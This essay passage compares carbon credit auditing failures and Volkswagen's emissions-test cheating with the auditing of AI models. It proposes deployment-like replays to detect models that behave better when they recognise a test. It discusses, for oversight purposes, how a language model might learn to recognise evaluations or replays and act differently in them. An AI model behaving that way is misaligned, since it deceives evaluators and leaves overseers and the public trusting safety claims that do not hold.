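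Later work suggests that forest projects can provide benefits even when their credits are oversold. A 2025 study compared 66 project areas in 12 countries with similar places nearby. iDiv, a German research centre involved in the study, says many underperforming projects still delivered part of their promised benefit. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* adds in the rest of its title that the credits were oversold tenfold. Julia Jones, a scientist quoted in it, stresses that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects".

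The stove projects are the closest parallel to the problem of test-like contexts. Some methods award credits based on a stove's efficiency in a laboratory rather than in a home. Others rely on observers in kitchens, whose presence may change how people cook, or on surveys, in which people may say what they think the developer wants to hear. In one randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received a new stove also kept using the old one, and the researchers found no significant fall in firewood use. The method with the lowest risk of excess credits measures fuel use with a meter.

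Even with accurate measurement, payment can create bad incentives. Chemical plant owners could measure quite precisely how much HFC-23 they destroyed. But two of the plants produced less of it when they could not earn credits, which suggests that the credits had encouraged them to make extra gas in order to destroy it.

### The certifiers' replies

Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the law professor Cary Coglianese blame the overvaluing of carbon credits on the way the market pays auditors. They picked 95 Verra carbon projects already known to have received too many credits, and found that 21 of Verra's 33 auditors had helped audit them. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Giles counted more than 100 judgements auditors made in a single audit, each of which could favour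 the client.

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that only four auditors handled most of the troubled approvals, and that Verra suspended four over their work on rice projects. It adds that one group of stove projects involved alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive. Both counts can be right, since 21 firms may have been involved while four handled most of the troubled approvals. Neither count shows whether the payment system was at fault. Finding out would require comparing how often the same auditors approved bad projects when clients paid them and when they didn't, as the Gujarat experiment did.

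Verra also defends letting developers pay their auditors by saying that nearly every industry does it. This is true, but Gujarat's factories did it too, so the practice being common doesn't show that it works. The ratings firm Renoster proposed a system much like Gujarat's reform, with auditors assigned at random, paid from a global fund, and given bonuses for finding excess credits. Mongabay reports that Verra declined, saying that random assignment would be complicated and that sending auditors from other regions could double the cost of an audit. The cost objection has some force for a forest in the Congo, but less for an AI model that an evaluator can test over a secure connection.

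Verra argues that an auditor's job is to determine "whether a project has credibly followed the rules". The auditors' trade association agrees, and says that issuing credits is the registry's responsibility. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints a response in which critics point out that Verra itself had said auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". Buyers therefore heard a promise that the climate impacts were real, when the auditors were promising only to check whether projects had followed the rules.

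If auditors checked the rules correctly and the credits were still inflated, the rules were at fault. Verra partly accepts this, since it has replaced its older forest and stove methods. In its *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market*, Verra said it had not yet issued any credits under the new methods, so there were no results to judge. It still disputes the comparison studies, arguing that developers deliberately choose forests under unusual threat, so nearby forest is a poor guide to what would have happened without the projects. This is a reasonable worry about any single estimate, but it would have to explain a very large gap across several independent studies.

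In October 2025, Verra finished reviewing the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe and estimated that it had issued the project 15.2 million excess credits, according to REDD-Monitor's *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw"*. Companies had already used credits from the project to offset their emissions. CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting* objects that Verra left the developer to replace the excess credits, which the developer might not be able to do.

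Verra's own examples include alleged fraud and poor auditing, so faulty methods don't explain every inflated credit. But where the method was faulty, better auditors would have approved the same wrong number. Probst told Mongabay that even with the audits fixed, "you still often have flawed methodologies".

In an AI audit, the choice of deployment-like contexts has the same role as the baseline. An evaluator assigned at random and paid from a fund could confirm every replay and every calculation, even if the replays were nothing like what customers do. If a system card then called the result "independently verified", it would describe the procedure accurately but mislead readers about the model.

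### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

American regulators approved new cars mainly on laboratory tests. A car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments measured the exhaust. In these tests, Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable equipment from three diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work, partly hoping to show Europeans that diesels could be clean under strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed laboratory tests. The third car,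 a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' results.

Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. It then designed a laboratory test that repeated one part of the standard test, and saw emissions rise as the test went on. Volkswagen's explanations did not account for the rise. When regulators made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests.

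The EPA announced Volkswagen's violation in September 2015. The cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen soon said that up to 11 million worldwide were affected.

### What changed on the road

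The European Union had been developing an on-road test since 2011, because researchers knew that diesels polluted more outside the laboratory. New types of car had to pass it from September 2017, and all new cars from September 2019. A tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, along country roads and on a motorway, while portable equipment measures the exhaust.

The EU's first on-road emissions rules let diesel cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Later rules cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.10. The allowance covered errors in the portable measuring equipment and gave manufacturers time to adapt, though critics saw it as permission to break the limit. The rules did at least make public how far road emissions could legally exceed the laboratory limit.

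A manufacturer can still prepare for a published driving test. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter, but it did not say which conditions. An AI auditor can similarly keep some deployment-like contexts hidden from the developer.

### Comparing the road test with an AI replay

| Step in an AI replay | What happened with the cars |
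|---|---|
| State the claim and its limit | The certificate implied that emissions would stay below a legal limit in normal use |
| Build deployment-like contexts | The researchers chose city, motorway and hill routes |
| Keep the model version fixed | They measured the same cars in the laboratory and on the road |
| Compare the two scores | The Jetta passed in the laboratory and emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road |
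| Remove cues to find the cause | California changed the laboratory test's pattern and watched emissions rise |
| Narrow or withdraw the claim | Regulators refused to approve new models without an explanation |

The Jetta's emissions were at or below the legal limit in the laboratory and at least 15 times the limit on the road. Measured in multiples of the limit, its ED was therefore −14 or lower, and the claim that it met the limit in use would be ED-inverted.

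The road test changed the task, which a proper replay would keep the same. Hills and traffic make an engine work harder than the laboratory pattern does, and some of the extra pollution might have come from that. The BMW helped to show whether the roads were the cause because it was driven on similar ones. An AI auditor could likewise replay the same tasks on a second model. If both models behaved much worse, the new contexts might be harder, but if only one did, its response to the test would be a likelier cause.

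Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to cheat, and investigators could find that code and make the company explain it. A language model, however, may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code to find. A large ED is therefore evidence that a safety claim is wrong, but it doesn't show that the developer lied. The behaviour is also harder to fix than Volkswagen's, because Volkswagen's engineers knew which switch they had built. A developer that trains its model to behave well in the replay may only teach it to recognise replays.

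Nitrogen oxides are also much easier to measure than misconduct. Laboratories with working instruments will roughly agree on how many milligrams came out of an exhaust pipe, but evaluators may disagree about whether a model was hiding a mistake. A small ED could come from an AI judge's errors alone, whereas the Jetta's excess emissions were far too large for any plausible equipment fault to explain.

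Finally, the researchers could test an ordinary car on an ordinary road without endangering anyone or needing Volkswagen's permission. An outsider with a customer's access can test a released model in a similar way for harmless behaviour, such as flattering the user, but not for behaviour that would harm other people. Outsiders also can't do this with a model that a company uses only internally.
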